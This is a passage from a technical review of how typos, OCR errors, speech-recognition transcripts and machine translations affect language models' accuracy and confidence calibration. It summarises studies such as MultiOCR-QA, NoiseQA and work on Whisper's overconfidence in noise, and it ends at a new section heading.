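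Such an error would also distort calibration, because a well-calibrated model looks overconfident when a grading program marks its right answers as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a severe case in tests of five small open models. Their grading program read only the first character of each response. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, many responses began with a word such as "Let", and average accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer raised measured accuracy to 76%. A typo test can produce the same error whenever typos change how a model begins or lays out its response.

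### Why few experiments measure confidence here

Some commercial models return only text, without the probabilities used to generate it. Shimgekar and colleagues could therefore measure the entropy of the output probabilities and the perplexity of the answers for the open models, but not for GPT-5-nano or Gemini-2.5-Flash. Perplexity is lower when a model gives its own answer a higher probability. In the open models, entropy rose on all three question sets as the added word became more offensive, which suggests less certainty, but perplexity fell slightly on two of them, which suggests more.

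Without token probabilities, experimenters have to rely on stated confidence or sampling agreement, which both need extra requests or longer answers. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness, and collected one answer per version, so nobody can compute sampling agreement from their results.

As a result, Brittlebench can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 became overconfident. Three other experiments measure how confidence changes when a prompt is altered, but none of them uses typos, so they are only indirect evidence about misspelled prompts.

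### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question in five versions that differed in phrasing, the order of the instructions, the number of examples, the output format or the framing.

They found that a seemingly minor choice in computing token-probability confidence has a large effect on ECE. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.30 and option B 0.10, and spreads the rest over words such as "The". One definition uses the probability of the chosen letter as it stands. The other divides it by the total for all the option letters in the set L:

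$$c_{\text{raw}}=P(A)=0.30,\qquad c_{\text{norm}}=\frac{P(A)}{\sum_{l\in L}P(l)}=\frac{0.30}{0.40}=0.75$$

If the model is right in 75% of such cases, it is perfectly calibrated under the second definition and underconfident by 0.45 under the first. Researchers report both results as ECE.

For the five main models, switching between the definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt version. The change was greater than 0.20 in about a quarter of them. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.891 with the first definition and 0.066 with the second. These differences are much larger than the changes in ECE that typos caused in the French benchmark, so comparing ECE between studies that use different definitions would be meaningless.

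The choice could matter even within a single typo experiment. A misspelled question may make a model more likely to begin with a comment such as "I think you mean". This would lower the raw probability of every option letter and make the model seem less confident, even if its preference among the options had not changed.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, stated confidence was far worse calibrated than token-probability confidence. The token-probability figures use the second definition.

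| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' stated confidence averaged about 0.85 to 0.98, but they answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities were quite well calibrated on the same questions. On the four easier tests, the difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probabilities was usually small, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated.

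Models can also fail to state their confidence in a readable form. With one phrasing of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five tests. A researcher who drops the unreadable replies would compute ECE from a small and possibly unusual part of the data. If typos make replies harder to read, researchers would have to report how many they dropped at each noise level.

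These results come from small models, and commercial models may state their confidence more accurately. Within this group, the number of parameters did not reliably predict how much accuracy varied across prompt versions. Among ten models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the test, and none of these values was statistically significant.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

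*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's confidence stays the same when only the wording of a prompt changes, and whether it changes when the answer does. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and ten ways of obtaining confidence.

To measure robustness, they worded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question. They kept the answers that meant the same thing and computed the standard deviation of their confidences. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation, so a score of 1 means the wording did not affect confidence.

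To measure sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to the same prompt, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest. The score is the absolute difference between two averages: the confidence gap between answers from the two groups and the confidence gap between answers within the largest group. Suppose seven answers are "Paris" and three are "Lyon". If all ten have a confidence of 0.9, sensitivity is 0. If the "Lyon" answers have a confidence of 0.5 instead, it is 0.4. Swapping the two values also gives 0.4, so a high score doesn't prove that the better answer has the higher confidence.

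These are the averages over all the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Readout from the question only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of these four and the worst calibrated. It barely changed with either the wording of the instructions or the answer, so high robustness is not evidence that a confidence estimate is good.

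The last row shows that a readout can be well calibrated and still have the same weakness. This readout has by far the lowest ECE of the four, but it uses only the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer is given. If two answers to the same question are "Paris" and "Lyon", it gives both the same confidence. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

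The robustness scores for token probabilities seem surprisingly high given Kim and Kang's finding that these probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer. But Kim and Kang compared the bare question with a full prompt, a much bigger change than rewording the same instruction. Typos in the question may fall in between. Xia and colleagues left out sampling agreement because their measures themselves depend on comparing several answers.

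The low sensitivity of stated confidence is the more worrying result for typos. If a misspelling changes a model's answer, its stated confidence may well stay the same. An experimenter could test this by collecting stated confidence for questions whose answers change.

### Confident errors that small changes may not reveal

One could try to detect unreliable answers by altering a question slightly and checking whether the answer changes. This works only if wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, examined whether confident errors are unstable.

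He first gave 532 yes-or-no factual questions to gpt-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, and asked for its confidence in each answer. The model got 36.1% of the questions wrong, including 21.1% that it got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so more than half of its mistakes were confident ones. When a cautious prompt allowed the model to decline, confident errors fell to 2.8% of all questions, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions.

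The internal states of gpt-4.1-mini are not public, so Okutomi ran 40 questions that it had answered confidently and correctly, and 40 that it had answered confidently and wrongly, through three open models. He added a small amount of random noise ε to the vectors that represent the words and measured how far the hidden state h moved in relation to the noise:

$$S=\frac{\lVert h_{\text{noisy}}-h_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}$$

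The average hardly differed between questions answered correctly and those answered incorrectly. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 16.8 for correct answers and 17.1 for wrong ones, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was 4.51 for both. Paraphrasing the questions gave similar results in two of the models, though with only 12 questions per group.

This is weak evidence that confident errors survive small changes, because the mistakes were made by gpt-4.1-mini and the open models may have answered the same questions correctly. The main measurement was also how a hidden state moved, not whether a wrong answer came back. Ding's results with repeated sampling are more direct, since GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer, but the question was identical each time. To test this with typos, one could misspell the questions that a model gets confidently wrong, ask them again, and count how often the wrong answer returns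 with the same confidence.

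## Questions asked of scanned documents

When someone asks a model about a scanned letter or invoice, the question usually has no typos or spacing errors, and the damaged text is in the document that contains the answer. The model can interpret the question correctly and still take a wrong name or number from the page.

### How character recognition fails

Typists hit neighbouring keys, while optical character recognition (OCR) confuses characters that look alike, such as 3 and 8. Old print makes this worse. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) point out in *MultiOCR-QA* that older German texts use a long form of the letter s, which software often reads as f or l. In one of their German passages, "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft" (a parliamentary delegation) starts with an L instead of a T, "Bürgermeister" ("mayor") ends in a t instead of an r, and "und von" is run together as "undvon".

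OCR can omit text as well as garble it. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of financial documents, found that specialized OCR programs kept garbling the same word, turning "transferor" into "transfessor", "transforor" or "transfeder". General-purpose models that read images made less predictable errors, and GPT-5 left out an entire paragraph containing financial facts. A model that answers questions from such a transcript may have no sign that a paragraph is missing.

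Names and numbers are especially vulnerable to character errors because the surrounding text gives few clues to the correct reading. Most German readers can correct "Bürgermeistet", but not a misread amount or unfamiliar surname. In an example from *Reasoning-OCR* (2025), a model reads "28.88" in small text as "28.86". Piryani and colleagues cite earlier work in which the score for recognising names fell from 90% to 50% as the character error rate rose from 2% to 30%.

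The character error rate counts all character errors equally. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) objects that the harm from an error depends on what the character means and how someone uses it. A wrong letter in "the" rarely matters, but a wrong digit in an invoice total does.

### Historical documents in three languages

In an earlier study, *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on raw OCR text and one on the corrected version. The worse the OCR, the more the two models differed in the word similarities they learned.

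Piryani and colleagues instead gave damaged text to already trained models. They collected historical documents that had both raw OCR text and a corrected version. They then used a language model to generate questions from the corrected text, so the questions contain no OCR errors. There are 875 questions in English, 10,004 in French and 39,200 in German.

They divided the passages in each language into three noise levels of about equal size by character error rate:

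| Language | Low | Medium | High | Median character error rate | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | below 5.8% | 5.8% to 12.4% | 12.4% or more | 7.3% | 27% |
| French | below 3.6% | 3.6% to 5.6% | 5.6% or more | 4.4% | 18% |
| German | below 24.5% | 24.5% to 27.6% | 27.6% or more | 25.9% | 87% |

The noise labels cover different error rates in each language. An error rate of 5.7% counts as high noise in French but low noise in English. The boundary between low and medium noise in German is about twice the threshold for high noise in English. Comparing the languages therefore mostly means comparing good scans with bad ones.

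Six open models answered each question twice, once from the corrected passage and once from the raw one. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer.

| Model | English, corrected | English, raw | French, corrected | French, raw | German, corrected | German, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 43.0 | 15.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 51.7 | 51.4 | 41.3 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
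| Gemma 2 27B | 58.1 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Mixtral | 57.7 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 17.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.7 | 50.2 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 16.4 | 6.5 |

OCR errors lowered every model's score by 9 to 14 percentage points in English and French. In German, the models lost about 60% or more of their correct answers. German scores were low even with corrected text, probably because the expected answers average almost six words and a response has to contain them exactly.

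These scores give little support for Piryani and colleagues' description of larger models as relatively robust. In English, Llama 3.3 70B lost 13.5 points and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.0. The published percentages imply that the English results come from only about 520 questions, so the 1.5-point difference may be due to chance.

Some of the loss also comes from the scoring. In one example, the model answers "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying an OCR error from the passage. A reader would know who that is, but an exact comparison with "Bürgermeister Mousson" counts it as wrong. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, fell by at most 9.2% in English, 1.8% in French and 8.7% in German. But BERTScore may be too lenient, since an answer with the wrong year is very similar to the right one. The choice of score, like the grading errors in the coding test, would also affect measured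 calibration.

Piryani and colleagues also used Gemma 2 27B to compare kinds of OCR error. In English and French, BERTScore fell most steeply as substitutions became more frequent, while insertions did little harm until there were many of them. The errors came from real scans, so a passage with many substitutions may well have many other errors too, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each kind.

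### Finding the right passage

The models in this experiment received the passage that contained the answer, but in a large archive a system has to find that passage first. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects passages and a language model answers from them. OCR errors can harm both steps. For example, a search for a name may miss every page on which the scanner misread it. Piryani and colleagues cite a study in which search results began to deteriorate at a word error rate of 5%, well below the median in any of their three languages.

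*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about scanned documents on eleven document types, changing only the OCR model. With perfect text, the system answered every question correctly. On history books, its accuracy ranged from 8.6% with text from GPT-4o to 83.5% with text from Hunyuan-OCR, a specialized model. High OCR accuracy did not guarantee correct answers. For one document type, it was 82.9%, but only 53.0% of the answers were correct. The reported results cover accuracy but not confidence.

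A failed search may also affect calibration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that language models are poorly calibrated, especially when the search returns noisy passages. "Noise" here refers to the retrieved passages, not to misread characters. But a misread keyword can make the search return the wrong passage, so OCR errors could indirectly cause the same problem.

### Correcting the text first

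A language model can also try to restore the text before anyone asks a question about it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) describes a system that restores Spanish text one paragraph at a time to reduce the risk that the model invents text.

Piryani and colleagues tested restoration on 500 questions per language, with Gemma 2 27B both correcting the text and answering. In a second test, Gemma answered from the raw text and then corrected its answer. These are the percentages of responses containing the expected answer:

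| Text or correction | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text from the dataset | 57.6 | 52.4 | 12.8 |
| Raw OCR text | 45.6 | 41.4 | 5.6 |
| Passage corrected by Gemma | 42.8 | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Answer corrected by Gemma | 41.3 | 19.0 | 4.8 |

Both kinds of correction lowered the score in all three languages. The only clear improvement was in the share of English answers that matched exactly, which rose from 9.0% to 12.2% when the passage was corrected.

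The prompt may explain some of the harm. Gemma was told to reply "Not able to correct" if it could not fix the mistakes, and such a reply would leave no passage to answer from. Gemma may also have modernized old spellings, so the answers no longer matched the expected ones. The spelling checker in the French typo benchmark did better, but on a more favourable test.

Correcting the text can also harm calibration. If a model replaces an illegible date with a plausible one, whoever reads the corrected text can no longer tell that the date was in doubt.

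### One sentence, two kinds of damage

Suppose a local history contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1873." In one scan the year becomes "187#", and in another it becomes "1878". A user asks when the bridge opened.

In the first case, the model can detect that a digit is missing and either answer "in the 1870s" with high confidence or give a specific year with low confidence. If nothing else in the document narrows down the date and all ten digits are equally likely, its confidence in any one year should be 0.1.

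In the second case, the sentence looks correct, so the model will probably give the wrong answer, 1878. The usual confidence measures are unlikely to reveal the error. Because that year appears in the text, its token probability should be high and repeated runs should agree. Both scans have one wrong character out of 26, a character error rate of about 0.04.

A calibrated model would have to allow for misread years that it can't see. Let s be the share of years that the OCR software reads correctly, and v the share of misread years that still look like years. When a year looks sound, the probability that it is right is

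$$c=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,v}$$

If every misread year is visibly wrong, then every year that looks plausible is correct. At the median English error rate of 7.3%, with errors spread evenly over the characters, all four digits of a year survive in 0.927⁴ = 74% of cases. If half of the misread years still look like years, the share of plausible-looking years that are correct is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.13) = 0.85. A model that copied each of these years with a confidence of 0.99 would be overconfident by 0.14. Real OCR errors tend to cluster, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

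Other parts of a document can expose a wrong digit. If a scanned text says that a bridge opened in 1878 and the next sentence says that it closed "eleven years later, in 1884", 1878 can't be right. Bank statements allow a similar check, because each balance has to follow from the previous one. When the document has no such check, someone has to compare the text with the original page.

With newer OCR software, a larger share of the remaining errors may be hidden. Some of this software uses models that combine what is visible on the page with knowledge of language. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that this knowledge may become a liability on badly degraded pages, where the model can produce text that isn't there. Such text may be easier to read than a garbled string like "187#", but it gives readers less warning that something is wrong.

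The loss of accuracy on OCR text is well documented, but the effect of OCR text on calibration is not. Piryani and colleagues did not measure confidence, and no study found so far compares calibration on raw and corrected versions of the same documents. Calibration can be measured in this setting. *Where is this coming from?* (2025) notes that DUDE, a benchmark of questions about documents, includes confidence scores from some models and reports ECE. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) adds simulated OCR errors to company filings and tests whether a model reports that a document is insufficient, which measures abstention rather than calibration.

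### Models that read the page image

A model that works directly from the image can detect that a digit is blurred, so it has a better chance of lowering its confidence in that case. A text model receives only the OCR program's choice of digit.

Small models' stated confidence doesn't seem to fall when images are degraded. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 image conditions. In severe low light, it still averaged 0.87, though only 22% of the answers were right. A measure of the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, although each condition had only about 100 questions. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), which also used degraded images, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 in a 7-billion-parameter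 model and 0.61 in a 2-billion-parameter one, both compressed to save memory. The smaller model gave a readable number only 64% of the time.

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested whether confidence can be used to decide when a model should not answer questions about text in images. They measured abstention accuracy, the share of questions that a system either answers correctly or declines when its answer would have been wrong. For most methods, the system declined when confidence was below a threshold chosen using separate questions. The table shows results on OCRBench v2, which includes documents and text in photographs. The first row is calculated from the other published scores.

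| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Declining every question | about 0.56 | about 0.61 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.418 | 0.453 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.592 | 0.436 |
| Token probability | 0.665 | 0.700 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Readouts from hidden states | 0.789 | 0.797 |

Qwen's scores imply that it never answered "I don't know", although more than half of its answers were wrong. Its stated confidence was barely more useful than declining every question, and Gemma's was much less useful than declining every question.

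Sampling agreement did better, despite a weakness in how Yao and colleagues computed it. They compared answers by the share of matching characters, since answers to OCR questions are often free text. By this measure, the speed limits "50 mph" and "60 mph" score 0.83 because five of their six characters match. The measure can therefore hide the single-digit errors that matter most.

The readouts work like the one Yadav and colleagues built for LLaDA, except that five of them, each fitted to a different layer, vote on whether the answer is right. They do not always transfer to other kinds of questions. When Yao and colleagues fitted Qwen's readouts to charts, maps and web pages, the readouts' abstention accuracy averaged 0.537 on the other three question sets, compared with 0.680 for sampling agreement. The experiment shows which signals help a system decide when to answer, but Yao and colleagues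 do not report ECE.

A model could also mark the doubtful characters instead of declining the whole question. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with parts of the answers blurred or covered. A model should transcribe characters that a person could still make out and leave a blank for those that nobody could. On the unclear characters, GPT-4o scored 36.1 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.6. A 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained for this task scored 61.3.

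The gap probably overstates the difference in how well the models recognise illegible text. GPT-4o scored even lower on the clear characters, at 22.8, although it did about as well as the trained model on ordinary questions about text in photographs. Much of GPT-4o's difficulty may have come from the required answer format, which lists clear and unclear characters separately and which the other model had been trained to use.

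## Questions answered from speech transcripts and machine translations

A voice assistant usually turns speech into text before a language model answers, and a translation system may first put a German question into English. Both steps cause errors that rarely look like typos. A misread digit in a scan can leave a string like "187#", whereas speech recognisers and translation systems usually write correctly spelled words even when they get the meaning wrong. The tokenizer splits these words normally, so the model can detect the error only if the sentence doesn't make sense.

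*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of questions from speech transcripts and machine translations. When someone read out "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?", Google's speech recogniser transcribed this as "how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl". The transcript no longer names the team, so a model can't determine which number to give if the passage describes both teams.

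A machine translation from Hindi turned "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" into "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?", which reverses the roles of the two markets. BERT answered the original question correctly but the translated one incorrectly. Apart from a missing letter in the name, the translated question looks normal, though a careful reader might notice that an earlier market can't replace a later one.

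### The same questions typed, spoken and translated

Ravichander and colleagues took 1,190 questions from the SQuAD reading test. Some people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing, and others read them aloud for speech recognition. Google's system translated the questions back into English from professional translations in ten languages. The researchers left the passages unchanged. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the expected answer.

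| Version of the question | Word error rate | BERT | RoBERTa | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.7 | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| Retyped | 7% | 81.8 | 83.4 | 68.3 |
| Translated from German | 43% | 80.0 | 82.1 | 66.9 |
| Spoken and transcribed | 31% | 67.1 | 73.6 | 57.6 |

Speech recognition did by far the most harm, partly because the recogniser left out punctuation. Adding a question mark to each transcript raised BERT's score by 6.5 points, more than a third of what it had lost. Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly only in their original form. The transcript was meaningless in 28% of them, differed only in punctuation in 14%, and replaced a word with one that sounds the same in only 4%. Many harmful transcripts can therefore be recognised as faulty from their meaning, though not from their spelling.

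Word error rate is a poor measure of the harm from translation because it counts every rewording as an error. "Who is the current chairman of the IPCC?" is a harmless rewording of "Who is the chair of the IPCC?", but its word error rate is 2/7, or 0.29. The harm also varied with the source language, as BERT's score fell by 6% on questions translated from German and by 16% on those from Thai.

Translation errors explained only some of the changed answers. A Hindi speaker checked 100 translated questions that BERT had answered correctly only in the original English. In 30 of them, the translation was a good paraphrase with the same answer, so the error came from BERT. In 31, the translation had changed the type of question, and 10 had reversed roles like those of the two markets.

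Spelling-based repair, which replaced unfamiliar words in the question with similarly spelled words from the passage, changed BERT's score on transcripts by about 0.2 points at most. Training BERT on artificial speech errors raised the score from 67.1 to 75.9. All these results concern the quality of the answers, not confidence.

### Speech and scanning errors at four levels

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, tested an early generation of chat models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. They used 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, which exist only as text, so they simulated the speech errors. They ran over 1,000 hours of recorded speech through a small speech recogniser and grouped the transcripts by word error rate. For each group, they trained a small language model to add similar errors to correct sentences. They simulated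 scanning errors with a program that replaced characters with lookalikes.

Mistral-7B answered 50.4% of the undamaged questions correctly. The table gives its accuracy on the damaged ones, before and after a language model tried to restore the text.

| Error type | Word error rate | No restoration | Restored by ChatGPT-3.5 | Restored by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 17.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 48.0% |
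| Speech | 19.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Speech | 23.7% | 46.9% | 50.1% | 48.8% |
| Speech | 31.5% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 46.5% |
| Scanning | 5.4% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 47.1% |
| Scanning | 14.9% | 46.8% | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| Scanning | 24.7% | 43.9% | 48.9% | 46.9% |
| Scanning | 35.0% | 45.3% | 45.9% | 47.0% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, but not steadily. With 1,000 questions, differences of a point or two between levels may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that scanning errors do more harm than speech errors at a similar word error rate. For Mistral, this is true at a word error rate of about 24%, but not at the lower or higher rates.

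Corrections by ChatGPT-3.5 recovered most of the accuracy lost to transcription errors up to a word error rate of 24%, and much less beyond that. Mistral's own corrections lowered its accuracy on undamaged questions from 50.4% to 46.6%. A model like this would need to correct only the damaged questions, which are hard to identify when the errors are correctly spelled words. The experiment did not measure confidence, and its models are now several generations old.

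### Where long transcripts break down

A transcript can also be the document that contains the answer, such as the record of a meeting. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) added noise to audio instead of text. They used a speech synthesizer to turn correct transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into audio, added echo and office sounds at five levels, and transcribed the results with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Including the originals, this gave seven versions of each transcript, with word error rates from 0 to about 0.9.

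A model's breaking point is the lowest word error rate at which it scores significantly lower than it does on the correct transcript. For meeting summaries, the breaking point was about 0.2, ranging from 0.07 to 0.3 across four models. Lower error rates may still do harm, since a larger test could detect smaller losses. The breaking points were high for labeling what each utterance does, such as asking a question, mainly because the models did badly even on correct transcripts.

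In question answering, GPT-4o-mini did better than Llama 3.1 8B on good transcripts but worse on bad ones, so a developer who compared them only on clean text would choose the wrong model for use in a noisy room.

Shapira and colleagues repaired one type of word at a time to find out which errors matter. They divided the relative improvement in the model's score by the square root of the reduction in word error rate. For example, a repair that raises the score by 6% and lowers the word error rate by 0.04 has a ratio of 0.06/√0.04 = 0.3. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions, the ratio was 0.31 for names, 0.21 for nouns, 0.09 for verbs and 0.07 for adverbs.

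The type of word also mattered for summaries. Repairing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the worst transcripts lowered their word error rate from about 0.9 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini summarized these repaired transcripts much better than unrepaired ones with the same 0.4 rate, so word error rate alone can't predict how well a model will do. Shapira and colleagues measured only task scores, so it is unknown whether confidence falls at the breaking point.

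### Whisper's confidence in noise

When a language model works from a transcript, both the recogniser's confidence in each word and the language model's confidence in its answer matter. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured the recogniser's confidence by mixing 400 recorded sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels and recording the probability that Whisper assigned to each token in its transcripts.

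At a noise level of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. A confident error is a wrong token with a confidence of at least 0.7. The last column gives ECE after a correction that Huo and colleagues developed.

| Speech relative to noise | ECE | Confident errors, share of all tokens | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 5.0% | 0.034 |
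| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 5.0% | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 5.1% | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 8.1% | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 12.7% | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 22.4% | 0.135 |

Huo and colleagues describe Whisper as well calibrated on clean speech, and it stayed well calibrated in moderate noise. Its word error rate began to rise quickly below 0 dB, but its ECE stayed near 0.04 down to −5 dB, so its confidence must have fallen roughly as much as its accuracy. In the heaviest noise, Whisper became badly calibrated, and more than a fifth of its tokens were confident errors. BERT was already badly calibrated at the mildest level of character noise.

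Even in mild noise, Whisper's confidence was only moderately good at separating correct tokens from wrong ones. A threshold set to make the two error rates equal would reject about 25% of correct tokens and accept about 25% of wrong ones. These figures exclude transcripts that Huo and colleagues removed as obvious inventions, and token confidence can't cover words that Whisper omitted.

The correction uses a small network to find tokens that are probably confident errors and applies a temperature above 1 only to those. Huo and colleagues trained the network on heavy noise, between −18 and −5 dB, where the correction reduced overall ECE by 58%. In lighter noise, between −5 and 0 dB, it doubled ECE. Temperatures fitted on clean text for BERT can likewise fail on noisy text.

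### Uncertainty that the transcript leaves out

A speech recogniser's well-calibrated probabilities help only if the next system can use them. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant for 15% of 80, and the recogniser gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.7 and "fifty" 0.3. It transcribes the word as "fifteen" and passes on only the text. The language model receives a clear, correctly spelled question and answers 12 with a confidence of 0.99.

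As with a misspelling that has two possible readings, the right confidence has to allow for both transcripts. The answer 12 is right only if the speaker said "fifteen", so its confidence should be 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69. A language model given only the written transcript can't make this calculation. Multiplying by the confidence of every word would make the confidence too low, because many misheard words don't affect the answer. If the recogniser is overconfident, as Whisper is in heavy noise, the calculated confidence will still be too high.

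A stronger language model may not do much to offset speech recognition errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that these errors caused a similar relative loss in performance in language models of different ability, and attributed this mainly to information lost during speech recognition.

One remedy is to pass the recogniser's confidence scores along with the text. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) does this with a language model that corrects transcripts of disordered speech. On spontaneous speech, the corrected transcripts had a word error rate of 9.48% with the confidence scores and 10.56% without them. On another test set, the error rate was slightly higher with the scores (4.95%) than without them (4.69%). These figures don't measure confidence in answers based on the transcripts.

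A recogniser can also pass on several possible transcripts. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) gave the recogniser's top five transcripts of each utterance to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. On meeting recordings, the model's corrections removed 6% of the word errors. Always picking the most accurate of the five would have removed 28%, so the alternatives contained much more useful information than the model extracted.

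In the Korean experiment, a model that processes sound directly, without a transcript, did better in noise than a recogniser combined with a similar language model. But direct models may be less exact about details. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which a direct model understood the general request but replaced "rap" with "rock", while the system with a transcript got the word right. Neither result shows whether direct models are better calibrated.

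### When to ask the speaker

Asking a speaker to repeat something can supply information missing from both the transcript and the original recording. Parashar and colleagues built PARDON, a program that decides when an unclear passage is worth interrupting the speaker for. It runs alongside the speech recogniser and estimates how many errors a clean repetition would fix.

To train it, they compared the recogniser's output for the same speech recorded by a distant microphone and by one close to the speaker. Errors that disappear in the close recording are worth asking the speaker about. The recogniser may still confuse "flour" with "flower" however clearly the speaker repeats the word, so that error is not worth an interruption.

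For each token, the program estimates the probability e of a fixable error, the probability d that such an error consists of missing words, and the number ℓ of missing words. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is

$$m=e\,[(1-d)+d\,\ell]$$

Each word takes the highest value of m among its tokens. The program then subtracts a cost c_R for repeating the word and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

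$$C_k=\max(0,\;C_{k-1}+m_k-c_R)$$

The program interrupts once the total has fallen from its peak by c_I, the penalty for an interruption, so that it doesn't ask while the speech is still unclear. Suppose c_R is 0.2, c_I is 0.5 and five words have scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0. Subtracting c_R from each score gives running totals of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. After the fifth word, the total is 0.5 below its peak, so the program asks the speaker to repeat the first two words. It quotes the surrounding words to show which part to repeat, and a language model then replaces only that part.

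The recogniser's own uncertainty would be a poor basis for such questions. When Parashar and colleagues set the threshold so that 70% of the flagged tokens in meeting recordings were fixable errors, flagging tokens by the entropy of the recogniser's probabilities caught 4% of all fixable errors, compared with 32.5% for PARDON.

Asking for words to be repeated removed 16% of the word errors when the replies came from the close microphone and 23% when they came from a speech synthesizer. The burden was about six per minute, counting each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05. Few people would tolerate so many questions, and the test did not involve real speakers.

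PARDON aims to reduce word errors. A question-answering system could instead ask for clarification only when the likely transcripts lead to different answers, as "fifteen" and "fifty" do. Parashar and colleagues did not test this rule or measure how clarification affects answers and the system's confidence in them.

### Separating language from translation errors

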